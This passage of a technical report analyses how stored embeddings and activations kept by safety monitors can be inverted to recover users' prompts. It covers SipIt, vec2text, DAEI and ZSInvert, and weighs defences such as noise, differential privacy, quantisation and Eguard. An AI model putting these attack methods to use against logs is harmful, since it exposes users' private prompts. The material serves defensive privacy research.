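The prompts collide (get the same vector) exactly when *h*(θ) = 0. Because the components are real-analytic, so is *h*, and a real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve on a sheet of paper. Nikolaou and colleagues construct weights that give the two prompts different vectors, so *h* is not zero everywhere. Random starting weights therefore have zero probability of causing a collision, just as a randomly placed point has zero probability of landing exactly on the curve. The number of possible prompt pairs is finite, so the probability that any pair collides is also zero. A gradient descent step can stretch or bend the space of possible weights but cannot squash a region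 with volume into a set without any, so training does not create collisions.

Nikolaou and colleagues then looked for collisions among 100,000 real prompts in six models. They compared about five billion pairs and found none.

Real systems do not meet all the assumptions. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) notes that the guarantee may fail with common training shortcuts such as capping large gradients or computing in low precision. Stored numbers also have limited precision. A vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each holds 65,536 bits, and choosing one token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes about 17 bits. Possible prompts of 3,900 tokens therefore outnumber possible vectors, so some prompts must share a vector. Nearly all of those possible prompts are gibberish, so this overlap does little to protect real ones.

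Even if each prompt produces a unique vector, the prompt may still be hard to recover from it. A cryptographic hash is also unique for practical purposes, but nobody can compute the original text from it. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) therefore counts a model as invertible only if someone can find a practical way to invert it.

Nikolaou and colleagues' method, SipIt, lets an attacker who has the model's weights and every token's vector at one layer recover the prompt. The attacker tries each token in the vocabulary as the first token of the prompt, runs the model, and keeps the token whose vector matches the first stolen vector. With that token in place, the attacker finds the second in the same way, then each later one. A ten-token prompt with a vocabulary of 128,000 takes at most 1.28 million trials, although there are about 10⁵¹ possible prompts. SipIt also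 uses gradients to guess which tokens to try first, and on Llama-3.1-8B it needed to try only about 0.2% of the vocabulary per token. It recovered every test prompt exactly, in about nine minutes each.

### What rounding, pooling and missing weights change

Rounding the stored vectors stops SipIt only if the rounding is severe. The right token is still the closest match if rounding moves the stolen vector by less than half the smallest distance between any two candidate tokens' vectors at that position. When von Strauss rounded activations to 8 bits per number, no two sampled prompts collided. At 4 bits a few did, mostly in deep layers. Nikolaou and colleagues recovered every prompt from models whose weights, rather than activations, were rounded to 4 bits.

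Pooling or keeping only the last token's vector stops SipIt, because the attacker no longer has a separate vector to match at each step. Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem implies that the last token's vector still identifies the prompt, but they leave efficient recovery of the prompt to future work. Neither option makes the record harmless, since even averaged activations revealed the patient's gender in the test on clinical notes.

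An attacker needs the model's weights to run SipIt. Keeping the weights secret therefore protects a company against outsiders who steal only the activations, but not against its own staff or an intruder who also takes the weights. The many services that run open models lack this protection because anyone can download the weights.

### Pooling and shuffling in a document index

*Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices* (Liu, Zhang and Xiao, 2026) tests pooling and shuffling on another kind of store with many vectors per item. Some search systems divide an image of a document page into about a thousand small squares and store one vector for each. A monitor that checks uploaded documents could keep the same kind of index.

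The researchers trained an image generator on about 683,000 public pages to redraw a page from its vectors, then read the result with text recognition software. They also used each redrawn page as a search query to see whether the original ranked first among 19,252 pages. As a baseline, they used the training page with the most similar vectors. These are the results for 2,000 test pages.

| Stored vectors | Words recovered | Names, numbers and acronyms recovered | Original page ranked first |
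|---|---|---|---|
| In order | 47% | 45% | 98.4% |
| Pooled to a third as many | 8% | 4% | 1.1% |
| Pooled to a ninth as many | 8% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Shuffled | 8% | 5% | 3.8% |
| Shuffled, then put back in order | 23% | 21% | 93.5% |
| Baseline | 23% | 15% | 19.9% |

This type of search ignores the order of the vectors, so they can be shuffled as a defence without affecting the search. But the encoder computes each vector in the context of the whole page, so each vector still contains clues to its position. The researchers trained a second model to predict each square's row and column, and used it to put the shuffled vectors roughly back in order. The redrawn pages contained no more of the right words than the baseline, but they contained more of the right names and numbers, and nearly all could be matched to the original page.

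Shuffling a language model's activations would protect even less against an attacker who has the model's weights. At each step of SipIt, the attacker could compare a candidate token's vector with all the stored vectors instead of just the next one. The right token would still produce a match, so the attacker would recover the tokens' order along with the text.

Pooling resisted the attack better, and the index kept 99% of its search quality with a third of the vectors and 98% with a ninth. However, Liu, Zhang and Xiao did not try to work out where the pooled vectors came from, although they had done so for the shuffled ones, so a better attack may exist. The encoder also matters. The same attack recovered only 8% of the words from a second encoder's unprotected index, though it still identified 70% of the pages.

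### Tools that translate activations into text

AI companies are developing ways to read activations. In December 2025, Anthropic presented Activation Oracles, language models trained to answer questions about their own activations in ordinary language. It has also published Natural Language Autoencoders, which turn Claude's internal activity into text.

Such tools could help overseers by revealing a plan or suspicion that the model never writes down. They also give a company a reason to log activations, because a better future tool could find misuse that today's probes miss. But activations encode the user's prompt as well as the model's reaction to it. Someone with both the log and the tool might learn which illness a user mentioned by asking the tool, without reconstructing the prompt.

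## Adding noise to stored embeddings

The simplest way to protect a stored embedding is to add small random numbers to it. In a 2023 test, vec2text, the inverter that repeatedly corrects its guesses, failed almost completely against noise too weak to harm search. But vec2text had not been adapted to the noise. An adaptive attacker, who knows which defence is in use and designs the attack around it, can undo much of the protection. Noise strong enough to give a conventional mathematical privacy guarantee makes the embeddings useless for monitoring.

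### How large the noise is

Researchers usually test Gaussian noise. To protect an embedding *z* of *d* numbers, the service stores

*y* = *z* + *n*,

where each number in *n* is a separate random draw from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The squares of the *d* draws add up to about *d*σ², so the noise has a length of about σ√*d*. For σ = 0.01 and *d* = 768, that is 0.01 × 27.7 ≈ 0.28, more than a quarter of the length of a vector that the encoder has scaled to length 1.

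In a high-dimensional space, random noise is almost perpendicular to the original vector. If the original vector has length 1 and the noise has length 0.28, the noisy vector has length √(1² + 0.28²) ≈ 1.04 by the Pythagorean theorem, and its cosine similarity to the original is 1/1.04 ≈ 0.96.

Search tolerates this noise better than inversion does. To compare *y* with a query *q* of length 1, a monitor computes *q* · *y* = *q* · *z* + *q* · *n*. Only the part of the noise that points along *q* affects the result, and its typical size is σ, or 0.01. An inverter uses all 768 numbers, so the full noise of 0.28 affects its result.

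### The 2023 test and its replication

Morris and colleagues added Gaussian noise to GTR-base embeddings of texts cut to 32 tokens, then ran vec2text with ten rounds of correction. They measured search quality with NDCG@10, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents rank near the top of the first ten results. In this table, the search scores are averages over 15 retrieval tasks, BLEU ranges from 0 to 1, and the cosine similarities are calculated for vectors of length 1.

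| σ | Cosine similarity to the original | Search quality (NDCG@10) | BLEU of vec2text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.302 | 0.80 |
| 0.001 | above 0.999 | 0.302 | 0.72 |
| 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.296 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

At a noise level of σ = 0.01, BLEU fell to 13% of its original value, while search quality fell by 2%. The loss in search quality was larger on some collections, reaching 6% on one set of news articles.

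The text of the 2023 paper probably misstates one noise level. It says that noise of 0.1 preserves retrieval and lowers BLEU by 10%, but this matches the paper's results for 0.001. On a collection of Quora questions, for example, noise of 0.1 cut search quality from 0.879 to 0.003. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025), which shares two authors with the 2023 paper, also treats noise of 0.1 as eliminating useful retrieval.

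Morris and colleagues treated the noise as part of the encoder, so it presumably affected queries as well as documents. This would explain why retrieval collapsed between σ = 0.01 and σ = 0.1. When a monitor compares two noisy vectors, it also multiplies one noise vector by the other, which adds a random error of about σ²√*d*. This error is only 0.003 at σ = 0.01 but 0.28 at σ = 0.1, which is easily enough to rank an irrelevant document above a relevant one.

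In 2025, Seputis and colleagues repeated the test on five of the collections, with 1,000 queries and 1,000 documents from each. They found the same pattern, and a noise level of 0.01 again gave the best balance. They also warned that the level needs precise tuning, because a small mistake can ruin retrieval.

In both tests, the inverter had learned only from clean vectors. Morris and colleagues acknowledged that training on noisy vectors might help it.

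### Removing the noise before inverting

*Denoising-Aware Inversion* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, August 2026) presented an attack called DAEI that removes part of the noise before inverting the embeddings. The paper assumes that the encoder adds fresh noise to every vector it returns, including those for the attacker's own texts. The attacker knows that the noise is Gaussian and can estimate σ to within about 1% by embedding one text ten times.

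Retraining vec2text on noisy vectors helps only a little, because its corrector works from the difference between the stolen vector and the vector of the current guess. With noise in both, that difference is

(*z* + *n*₁) − (*g* + *n*₂) = (*z* − *g*) + (*n*₁ − *n*₂),

where *g* is the clean vector of the guess. The two noise vectors are independent, so they rarely cancel out. Their difference has a length of about √2 × 0.28 ≈ 0.39. Even when the guess is exactly right and *z* − *g* is zero, the corrector receives a large difference and looks for mistakes that do not exist. The better the guess, the more the noise dominates.

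DAEI can remove some of this noise because embeddings of real text do not fill all 768 dimensions evenly. Wang and colleagues estimate that, around any given text, clean embeddings vary in only about 48 independent directions. The noise spreads over all 768 dimensions, so most of it lies in directions in which clean embeddings hardly vary.

A denoiser, a small network that turns a noisy vector into an estimate of the clean one, would normally learn from examples of both. The attacker in this experiment had no clean vectors. Training the denoiser to reproduce its noisy input would not work, since it would simply learn to leave the noise in. DAEI instead uses a formula from statistics, Stein's unbiased risk estimate. For a denoiser *h*, the estimated squared error is

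|*h*(*y*) − *y*|² + 2σ² div *h*(*y*) − *d*σ².

The divergence, div *h*(*y*), adds up how much each output number changes when the matching input number changes slightly. It penalises a denoiser for copying its input too closely. The whole expression, averaged over the noise, equals the average squared distance between the denoiser's output and the clean vector, even though it does not contain the clean vector.

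For example, a simple denoiser multiplies every number by a constant *c*, so its divergence is 768*c*. For a clean vector of length 1 and σ = 0.01, the noisy vector has a squared length of about 1.077.

| *c* | Error estimated from the noisy vector | True error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 0 + 0.154 − 0.077 = 0.077 | 0.077 |
| 0.93 | 0.005 + 0.143 − 0.077 = 0.071 | 0.071 |
| 0 (all zeros) | 1.077 + 0 − 0.077 = 1 | 1 |

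The attacker can therefore find the best *c*, about 0.93, without the clean vector. Rescaling does not change the vector's direction, so this denoiser would not help an inverter. But a neural network trained with the same formula on millions of noisy vectors can learn which directions embeddings of real text point in.

Wang and colleagues first trained a denoising network, then trained an inverter on the denoised vectors. Next they trained the two together, so that the denoiser would keep the details the inverter needed. Finally they trained a corrector that compares a denoised stolen vector with a denoised guess. They trained on up to seven million questions, answers and web passages, and tested on texts of up to 32 tokens with σ = 0.01.

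| Attack | BLEU, GTR-base | Token F1, GTR-base | BLEU, GTE-base | Token F1, GTE-base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vec2text trained on clean vectors | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| vec2text trained on noisy vectors | 0.19 | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| Denoiser and inverter trained separately | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.59 |
| DAEI | 0.49 | 0.77 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| vec2text on vectors without noise | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0.76 |

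The denoiser achieved this gain by removing surprisingly little noise. On GTR-base, it lowered the mean squared error by 29% and raised the average cosine similarity to the clean vectors from 0.918 to 0.932. The starting value is lower than the 0.96 calculated above, probably because the GTR-base vectors in this experiment were shorter than 1. A length of about 0.64 would explain the difference. The same σ distorts a short vector more than a long one, so the effect of a given σ can't be judged without knowing the length of the vectors.

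DAEI did even better on the type of text that a safety monitor is most likely to keep. It reached a token F1 of 0.89 on a collection of toxic prompts from Anthropic that was not in the training data. Vec2text also scored 0.89 on clean vectors. The noise made word order somewhat harder to recover, with a BLEU of 0.72 for DAEI compared with 0.81 for Vec2text. DAEI also recovered most of the words of Python code (F1 of 0.82) and medical exam questions (0.77). It did poorly on news articles (0.33), but these averaged about 61 tokens and were hard to recover even without noise.

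Varying the noise level gave little extra protection. DAEI was trained on vectors with σ = 0.01, yet its BLEU stayed between 0.44 and 0.49 at every level tested from 0.005 to 0.018, and was still 0.40 at 0.02. Wang and colleagues did not test stronger noise or report how many texts or names DAEI recovered exactly.

Gaussian noise of 0.01 probably gives less protection than the DAEI scores suggest. In practice, an attacker would often have an easier task. A service that adds noise after calling a commercial encoder cannot stop the attacker from calling the same encoder and getting clean vectors. The attacker could then add noise to these vectors and train a denoiser on the matching pairs. The attacker's guesses would also have clean vectors, so the corrector would have to handle noise only in the stored vector. The vec2text run on clean vectors was also weak compared with the 2023 attack,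 which reached a BLEU of 0.97 on GTR-base with beam search, though on different texts.

### Searching through the noise

The ZSInvert attack uses a language model to write candidate texts and keeps those closest to the stolen vector, without removing the noise. Zhang and colleagues tested it on web passages cut to 32 tokens, using four encoders. At σ = 0.01, token F1 was between 0.50 and 0.60, about the same as at σ = 0.001. At σ = 0.1, it fell to between 0.30 and 0.38, but that much noise also made the vectors useless for retrieval. They concluded that ZSInvert works as long as the embeddings remain useful for search.

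The attack is a search that ranks possible sentences by their similarity to one vector, just as a monitor ranks stored prompts. Noise that barely changes the monitor's ranking will therefore usually have little effect on the attacker's.

But when Wang and colleagues ran ZSInvert on noisy vectors, it recovered few of the right words. Its token F1 was 0.15 on GTR-base and 0.12 on GTE-base, with a BLEU of about 0.01 on both. Zhang and colleagues had reported F1 scores of 0.54 and 0.50 for the same encoders and noise level. One likely reason is that Zhang and colleagues let the attacker embed candidates with the clean encoder, while Wang and colleagues added noise to those vectors too. Zhang and colleagues also took their test texts from the same collection of web passages as the training data for ZSInvert's correction model. Neither paper separates these effects. The reconstructions in Wang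 and colleagues' test still had embeddings close to the target, with average cosine similarities of 0.86 and 0.96, so they may have captured the topic in different words.

An attacker with the clean encoder can also test a guess despite the noise. In the earlier example, an employer checked whether anyone had asked "How do I start a union at a warehouse?" and found a similarity of 1.000. With noise of 0.01, a correct guess would score about 0.96. The related question that scored 0.95 without noise would score about 0.92, so the employer could still easily tell the two apart.

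The noise makes two texts hard to tell apart only if their embeddings are extremely close. Let *D* be the distance between the clean vectors of the true text and a wrong guess. If both vectors have length 1, the true text scores higher against the noisy vector by *D*²/2 on average, with a random error of about σ*D*. Two texts with a cosine similarity of 0.99 are 0.14 apart, which gives the true text an advantage of 0.010 with an error of only 0.0014, so it almost always scores higher. At a similarity of 0.9999, the error is larger than the advantage, and the attacker often cannot tell which text is right. Only near-copies, such as two versions of a long document, are likely to be that close.

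### What a differential privacy guarantee requires

The attacks so far show only that particular amounts of noise fail against particular methods. Differential privacy limits what an attacker could learn by any method, including future ones. In its central form, a trusted operator collects everyone's data and adds noise to the statistics it publishes. In its local form, each record gets its own noise before anyone else receives it, so the local form applies to a store with one vector per prompt.

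A randomised procedure *M* satisfies local differential privacy with parameter ε if, for any two prompts *x* and *x*′ and any set of possible outputs *O*,

Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *O*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*x*′) ∈ *O*].

With ε = 1, no stored vector can be more than about 2.7 times as likely to come from one prompt as from another. An attacker who thinks two prompts are equally likely can be at most 73% sure of either one after seeing the vector. This limit applies to every pair of prompts, even ones as different as a question about bread and a question about bombs.

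Gaussian noise satisfies a slightly weaker version, which adds a small number δ to the right-hand side of the inequality. The classical formula for the amount of noise is

σ = Δ × √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε,

where Δ is the largest possible distance between two inputs. Vectors of length 1 can point in opposite directions, so Δ = 2. For ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the square root is √(2 × 11.74) ≈ 4.85, and σ is about 9.7.

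That σ is nearly a thousand times the 0.01 that preserves retrieval. With 768 dimensions, the noise would be about 270 times as long as the original embedding, and the noisy embedding would have a cosine similarity of about 0.004 to the original. Newer calculations give a somewhat smaller σ for the same guarantee, but it is still far above 0.01. In the 2023 test, search already failed at a σ of 0.1.

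Noise of 0.01 corresponds to an ε of roughly 20,000 for the two most distant vectors. A provider could truthfully advertise this as differential privacy, but the guarantee would be too weak to protect anyone.

### Guarantees that depend on distance

Local differential privacy is too strict for a monitor because it requires all prompts to look alike, while a monitor has to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. Metric differential privacy relaxes this requirement for prompts with very different embeddings:

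Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *O*] ≤ e^(ε × *D*(*x*, *x*′)) × Pr[*M*(*x*′) ∈ *O*],

where *D* is the distance between the two embeddings. Take ε = 10 and vectors of length 1. For two prompts with a cosine similarity of 0.99, the distance is 0.14 and the limit is e^1.4, or about 4. For two prompts with a similarity of 0.5, the distance is 1 and the limit is e^10, or about 22,000. The guarantee makes it hard to tell which of two very similar prompts a person wrote, but it does little to hide the subject. If the sensitive fact is that someone asked about HIV at all, metric privacy may not protect it. An ε in this definition applies per unit of distance, so it cannot be compared with an ε in ordinary differential privacy.

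The usual way to achieve metric privacy is the generalised Laplace mechanism, which adds noise of random length in a random direction, treating all directions alike. *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* (Tsai, Hsiao and colleagues, 2026) proposed SPARSE, which adjusts the noise to protect words the operator lists, such as diseases or names of people. SPARSE takes sentences that contain these words, makes copies without them, and trains a small classifier to tell the two groups apart using as few of the embedding's dimensions as possible. It then adds more noise to those dimensions and less to the others.

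Tsai and colleagues measured leakage as the share of sensitive words, such as names and places, that appeared in the attacker's reconstruction. They measured usefulness by how well the similarity between embeddings matched human ratings of sentence pairs, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement. These are the results for GTR-base on one collection, with vec2text as the attack.

| ε | Leakage, Laplace | Leakage, SPARSE | Usefulness, Laplace | Usefulness, SPARSE |
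|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 60% | 60% | 74 | 74 |
| 40 | 48% | 48% | 74 | 74 |
| 20 | 38% | 37% | 72 | 73 |
| 10 | 22% | 19% | 61 | 65 |
| 5 | 7% | 4% | 29 | 34 |

SPARSE usually did better than Laplace noise, but the difference was small. With either method, noise that barely affected usefulness left more than a third of the sensitive words exposed, and reducing leakage below 10% removed more than half the usefulness. SPARSE had a larger advantage for some facts in hospital notes. At ε = 10, it lowered leakage of the patient's sex from 88% to 28%, while Laplace noise lowered it to 43%. On another collection of sentence pairs, SPARSE leaked slightly more than Laplace noise at every ε from 20 to 40.

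Unlike the 2023 test, Tsai and colleagues' test included attackers who prepared for the noise by training each attack further on vectors from each defence. At ε = 10 with SPARSE, vec2text recovered 19% of the sensitive words, while a simple network that only predicts which words are present recovered 30%. On clean vectors, vec2text had been the stronger of the two. None of the attacks used a denoiser like DAEI's.

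SPARSE also does little to protect information the operator didn't list. When Tsai and colleagues protected the names of weekdays, leakage of those names fell by 76%, but leakage of unrelated words fell by only 12%. In another example, they protected the age in a note about a 68-year-old white man with diabetes, high blood fats and high blood pressure. The reconstruction omitted his age but still described a white man with diabetes and high blood fats. They counted this as a success because age was the only fact they meant to hide.

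The mathematical guarantee is also weaker in dimensions with less noise, because it uses a modified distance that gives differences there more weight. Tsai and colleagues prove that the guarantee matches the Laplace guarantee up to a constant factor, but their settings allow that factor to be as large as 1,000. An attacker who found traces of a disease in the supposedly harmless dimensions could face very little noise there.

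The ε values in these experiments are hard to apply elsewhere. Under the paper's sampling procedure, noise at ε = 10 in 768 dimensions has an average length of about 77. Yet search quality on the Quora questions was still 0.70, compared with 0.84 without noise. In the 2023 test, noise of length 28 reduced search quality to zero on a Quora collection with the same encoder. Both results can be right only if the vectors or the noise were scaled differently in the newer experiment. An operator who applied this paper's ε = 10 to vectors of length 1 would probably make the store useless.

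### Noise on repeated copies

Noise protects less when an attacker can get several noisy versions of the same vector. If each copy has fresh noise, the attacker can average them. The original vector stays the same while the random errors partly cancel out, so the average of *k* copies has noise of

σ / √*k*.

Averaging 25 copies cuts the noise to a fifth. If σ was 0.01, it becomes 0.002, the noise's length drops from 0.28 to 0.055, and the cosine similarity to the clean vector rises from 0.96 to above 0.998. Even an ordinary inverter would probably then recover much of the text, since noise with σ = 0.001 had little effect on vec2text.

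Wang and colleagues point out that an attacker cannot average away the noise on a victim's prompt if the system has released only one noisy vector for it. A monitor could easily release more than one by accident. It might add fresh noise each time it exports the store to a partner, when a user's program resends a prompt after a failed request, or when many people paste the same document. In the simplest calculation, differential privacy accounts for repeated releases by adding their ε values, so 25 releases with ε = 1 each guarantee a total ε of at most 25.

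The operator can avoid some of these leaks by adding noise to each embedding once and reusing the noisy copy for every export. For repeated prompts, it could generate the noise from the text and a secret key, so that the same text always gets the same noise. Identical prompts would then remain easy to link, and anyone who obtained the key and guessed the text could remove the noise.

Even if the noise is reused, an attacker can average across a user's different prompts. To find out whether the user has diabetes, for example, the attacker can score each prompt's vector for weak hints of it and average the scores. Each vector has its own noise, so averaging over 100 prompts cuts the random error to a tenth of what it is for one prompt. Noise therefore hides a frequent user's health or opinions less well than the wording of a single prompt.

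### Effects on detection

Most noise experiments measure search or sentence similarity, but many monitors use a classifier. *TextCrafter* (Tang, Jiang and Niu, 2025) measured the effect of noise on four classification tasks, none of which involved detecting misuse. The tasks covered the sentiment of financial news, the sentiment of film reviews, news topics, and harmful effects of drugs.

At σ = 0.1, vec2text's BLEU was below 0.02 on all four tasks. Classification accuracy fell from 86–98.5% without noise to 63–73%, so classifiers kept some of their accuracy at a noise level where retrieval had collapsed. This is plausible because a search has to find a few documents among thousands or millions, while a classifier only has to choose between a few broad groups.

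A monitor may still perform worse than the accuracy figures suggest. On financial news, accuracy was 65%, but the average F1 score across the classes, which gives rare classes as much weight as common ones, was only 0.36. The classifier evidently did badly on at least some classes. Misuse is rare, so a monitor could have high overall accuracy and still miss most of it.

Tang and colleagues also tested Gaussian noise set to satisfy local differential privacy. At ε = 4, accuracy in classifying film reviews as positive or negative was 52.5%, barely better than guessing. Their own method, TextCrafter, trains a network to choose the direction of the noise. The training rewards noisy vectors that stay close to the original and hide signs of personal information. TextCrafter kept accuracy between 74.5% and 79%, with a BLEU below 0.03. But they assumed that the attacker had no access to the trained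 network, and they reported no test with an inverter trained on TextCrafter's output, which is the kind of test that exposed the weakness of plain Gaussian noise.

A monitor can avoid losing accuracy on new prompts by running its classifier on the clean vector and adding noise only to the stored copy. The noise then affects only later work, such as searching old traffic for a newly discovered attack or retraining the classifier. The operator has to choose a noise level that keeps the stored vectors useful for that work, but at σ = 0.01 DAEI still recovered most of the words in toxic prompts.

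## Removing dimensions, bits or sensitive content

An operator can also protect stored embeddings by shortening them, rounding them, filtering out sensitive content or applying a secret transformation. Like mild noise, most of these methods disrupt an inverter trained on ordinary embeddings, but an attacker who knows the method can train one on protected embeddings. A learned filter called Eguard has the best published results, although its designers tested it against fairly weak attackers.

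### Fewer dimensions

The simplest way to shorten an embedding is truncation, which keeps only the first few hundred numbers. It works well with encoders trained to put the most important information first. OpenAI reported in 2024 that text-embedding-3-large vectors cut from 3,072 numbers to 256 outperformed the full 1,536-number vectors of the older ada-002 on a standard benchmark.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which a collection of embeddings varies most and keeps each embedding's position along those directions only. Random projection needs no such analysis. It multiplies each embedding *z* by a matrix *P* of random numbers,

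*y* = *Pz*,

where *P* has *k* rows and *y* therefore has *k* numbers. With suitable scaling, the distance between two projected embeddings is close to the original distance, with a typical error of 1/√(2*k*) of its size. For *k* = 256, that is about 4%.

The projection preserves distances, which lets a monitor search the shortened vectors but also helps an attacker. Suppose an attacker has a stolen vector and two candidate texts, the true one and another whose embedding lies 0.14 away from the true one's (a cosine similarity of 0.99). The attacker embeds both candidates, projects them with the same matrix and compares them with the stolen vector. The true text is still at a distance of exactly zero, and the wrong one is at 0.14, give or take 0.006. After new training, vec2text's correction loop would work in the same way, by writing a guess, embedding it, projecting it and comparing.

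The projection destroys information because many different vectors of 768 numbers have the same projection, so the attacker cannot restore the original vector. But the attacker wants the text, and two real texts will hardly ever share a projection.

A much shorter vector would hinder the attacker more, but it would also make the monitor less accurate. With 32 numbers, about three in every million unrelated prompts would have a cosine similarity above 0.7 by chance, so a search through a large store would start to return false matches.

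Applying PCA after adding noise can even help an attacker. Huang, Hong and Wei (2026), in *DeepInvert*, attacked noisy vectors of individual tokens and used PCA to cut them from 768 numbers to 384. This raised the share of tokens recovered from 31.6% to 34.9% with strong noise, and from 74.1% to 78.5% with weaker noise. Dropping half of the directions removes half of the noise's energy but very little of the token vectors' own. The attack did slightly worse with 256 numbers than with 384, so PCA does eventually remove useful information.

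### Fewer bits

Quantisation stores each number less precisely. Seputis and colleagues tested 8-bit quantisation on GTR-base embeddings. They scaled each vector so that its largest number became 127, rounded to whole numbers, and scaled the result back for searching. These are the results for 1,000 documents from each of five collections, with BLEU on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Collection | Search quality, original | Search quality, 8-bit | BLEU of vec2text, original | BLEU of vec2text, 8-bit |
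|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArguAna (arguments) | 0.281 | 0.281 | 59.1 | 19.0 |
| FiQA (financial questions and answers) | 0.207 | 0.206 | 38.5 | 16.0 |
| NFCorpus (nutrition and medicine) | 0.246 | 0.245 | 63.1 | 20.7 |
| Quora (questions) | 0.844 | 0.844 | 35.9 | 27.3 |
| SciFact (scientific abstracts) | 0.261 | 0.256 | 56.6 | 24.2 |

Search quality hardly changed, while BLEU fell by more than half on four of the five collections. BLEU fell least on the Quora questions, which are the most similar to short prompts. A second rounding method gave almost the same results. According to Seputis and colleagues, Zhuang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2024 when they tested other kinds of quantisation on a single collection of questions.

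The attacker in the 2025 test was not adaptive, because the inverter had been trained only on unrounded embeddings. Seputis and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train on rounded embeddings and recover some of the lost detail.

The effect is also surprisingly large. If a vector has length 1 and its largest number is 0.12, the rounding steps are 0.12/127 ≈ 0.001 wide, and the rounding errors have a combined length of about 0.008. In the 2023 noise test, noise more than three times as long lowered vec2text's BLEU by only a tenth. A few unusually large numbers in each vector would make the steps coarser, but probably not enough to explain the difference. An operator should repeat the rounding test before relying on 8-bit storage for privacy.

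Binary quantisation keeps only the sign of each number. The vector (0.3, −0.1, 0.5, −0.2) becomes 1010, and an embedding of 768 numbers shrinks from 3,072 bytes to 96. A monitor can still find close matches by counting the bits that differ between two embeddings. Two prompts whose original embeddings have a cosine similarity of 0.95 differ in about 78 of the 768 bits, while two unrelated prompts differ in about 384.

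Binary quantisation keeps only the sign of each number in an embedding. If the numbers roughly follow a bell curve, the result has a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the original, which is a larger distortion than Gaussian noise of 0.01 causes. But an attacker can repeat the rounding, while they cannot reproduce the unknown noise in a stolen vector. A correct guess at the prompt produces exactly the same 768 bits, so binary quantisation does not stop an attacker from testing guesses.

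Product quantisation compresses groups of numbers together. The operator might split each embedding into 96 blocks of eight numbers and replace each block with the one-byte index of the closest entry in a list of 256 typical blocks for that position. The result again takes 96 bytes. Anyone who has the lists can rebuild an approximate embedding from the indices. The search software needs the lists, so a thief who takes the store will often find them with it. The thief could then compress and rebuild the embeddings of public texts and train an inverter on the rebuilt embeddings.

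### How much text fits into 768 bits

A binary embedding, which keeps only the sign of each dimension, can still in principle identify a short prompt. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 32,000 takes log₂ 32,000 ≈ 14.97 bits, so choosing 32 tokens takes about 479 bits. A binary embedding of 768 bits has 2⁷⁶⁸ possible values, about 2²⁸⁹ times the number of possible 32-token texts.

This calculation does not prove that anyone can recover the prompt. An encoder places similar texts close together instead of spreading them evenly over the possible values, so two near-copies may end up with the same bits. Even a unique code can be infeasible to invert, as with a cryptographic hash. But binary embeddings are easier to invert by guessing than hashes are, because a nearly correct guess usually differs from the stolen code in only a few bits, so the attacker can tell whether the guesses are getting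 closer.

The calculation is more useful for showing when full recovery is impossible. Real language is predictable, so suppose a prompt carries only about 4 bits per token, which gives about 2¹²⁸ plausible prompts of 32 tokens. If an operator stored 64 bits per prompt, each code would fit 2⁶⁴ plausible prompts on average, and no inverter could reliably identify the one the user wrote. But 64 bits would usually be enough to identify the right prompt in an attacker's list of a million guesses, unless some guesses were nearly identical.

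### Training an encoder against a simulated attacker

Shortening and rounding affect harmless and sensitive information alike. A learned filter is meant to remove only what an attacker wants. Song and Raghunathan built one in 2020 by training an encoder φ together with a simulated attacker *A*. The training objective was

min over φ, max over *A*: λ log *P*_A(words of *x* | φ(*x*)) − log *P*_φ(next sentence | *x*).

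The first term is high when the simulated attacker predicts the words of the text *x* from its embedding. The second is low when the encoder can pick out the sentence that follows *x* in the book, its normal training task. Each training step updates the attacker to predict words better and the encoder to make those predictions worse. The constant λ sets how much weight privacy gets. A second version hides authorship instead of words by replacing the words in the first term with the author's name.

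The filter made inversion only about 30% less effective, a much smaller reduction than it achieved for authorship inference. Guarding against inversion also reduced the embeddings' usefulness more, especially with the older of the two encoder designs, probably because a sentence's meaning depends much more on its words than on who wrote it.

Song and Raghunathan trained the real attackers on the filtered embeddings, so the attackers adapted to the defence. But these attackers only produced lists of words, so an encoder that resists them may not resist vec2text. The defence also requires training the encoder, so a company that buys embeddings from OpenAI or Google cannot use it.

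### How Eguard works

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Privacy Risks in LLM Embeddings from Embedding Inversion*, proposed a filter that works on embeddings from any encoder. Eguard passes each finished embedding *e* through a 24-layer network that outputs a protected vector *ê* of the same length. Training reduces the mutual information between the text and the protected vector,

*I*(*x*; *ê*) = *H*(*x*) − *H*(*x* | *ê*),

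where *H*(*x*) is the uncertainty about the text before anyone sees the vector, and *H*(*x* | *ê*) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Suppose a prompt is one of 1,024 equally likely sentences, which is 10 bits of uncertainty, and the vector narrows the choice to four, or 2 bits. The mutual information is then 8 bits.

The network could reduce this to zero by giving every text the same vector, so training also rewards good performance on a chosen task, such as judging whether a film review is positive. The revised version, *Eguard* (2026), adds a term meant to preserve the difference between keywords and their opposites, such as "hot" and "cold".

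Eguard estimates the mutual information between texts and embeddings because it can't be calculated directly. A model compresses each text into a list of numbers. A second network then learns to predict whether a list and a protected embedding come from the same text. The better it does this, the higher the estimate.

The estimate can be too low. If the second network misses a pattern that connects texts to their vectors, the real leak may be large even when the estimate is small, and an attacker who finds that pattern could exploit it. *Eguard* includes a proof that some network can make the estimate as accurate as desired, but the proof does not show that the trained network is accurate enough.

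### Which attackers Eguard faced

Liu, Yao and colleagues attacked the embeddings with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model that, much like GEIA, generates text in one pass. These are the results for embeddings from the T5 encoder.

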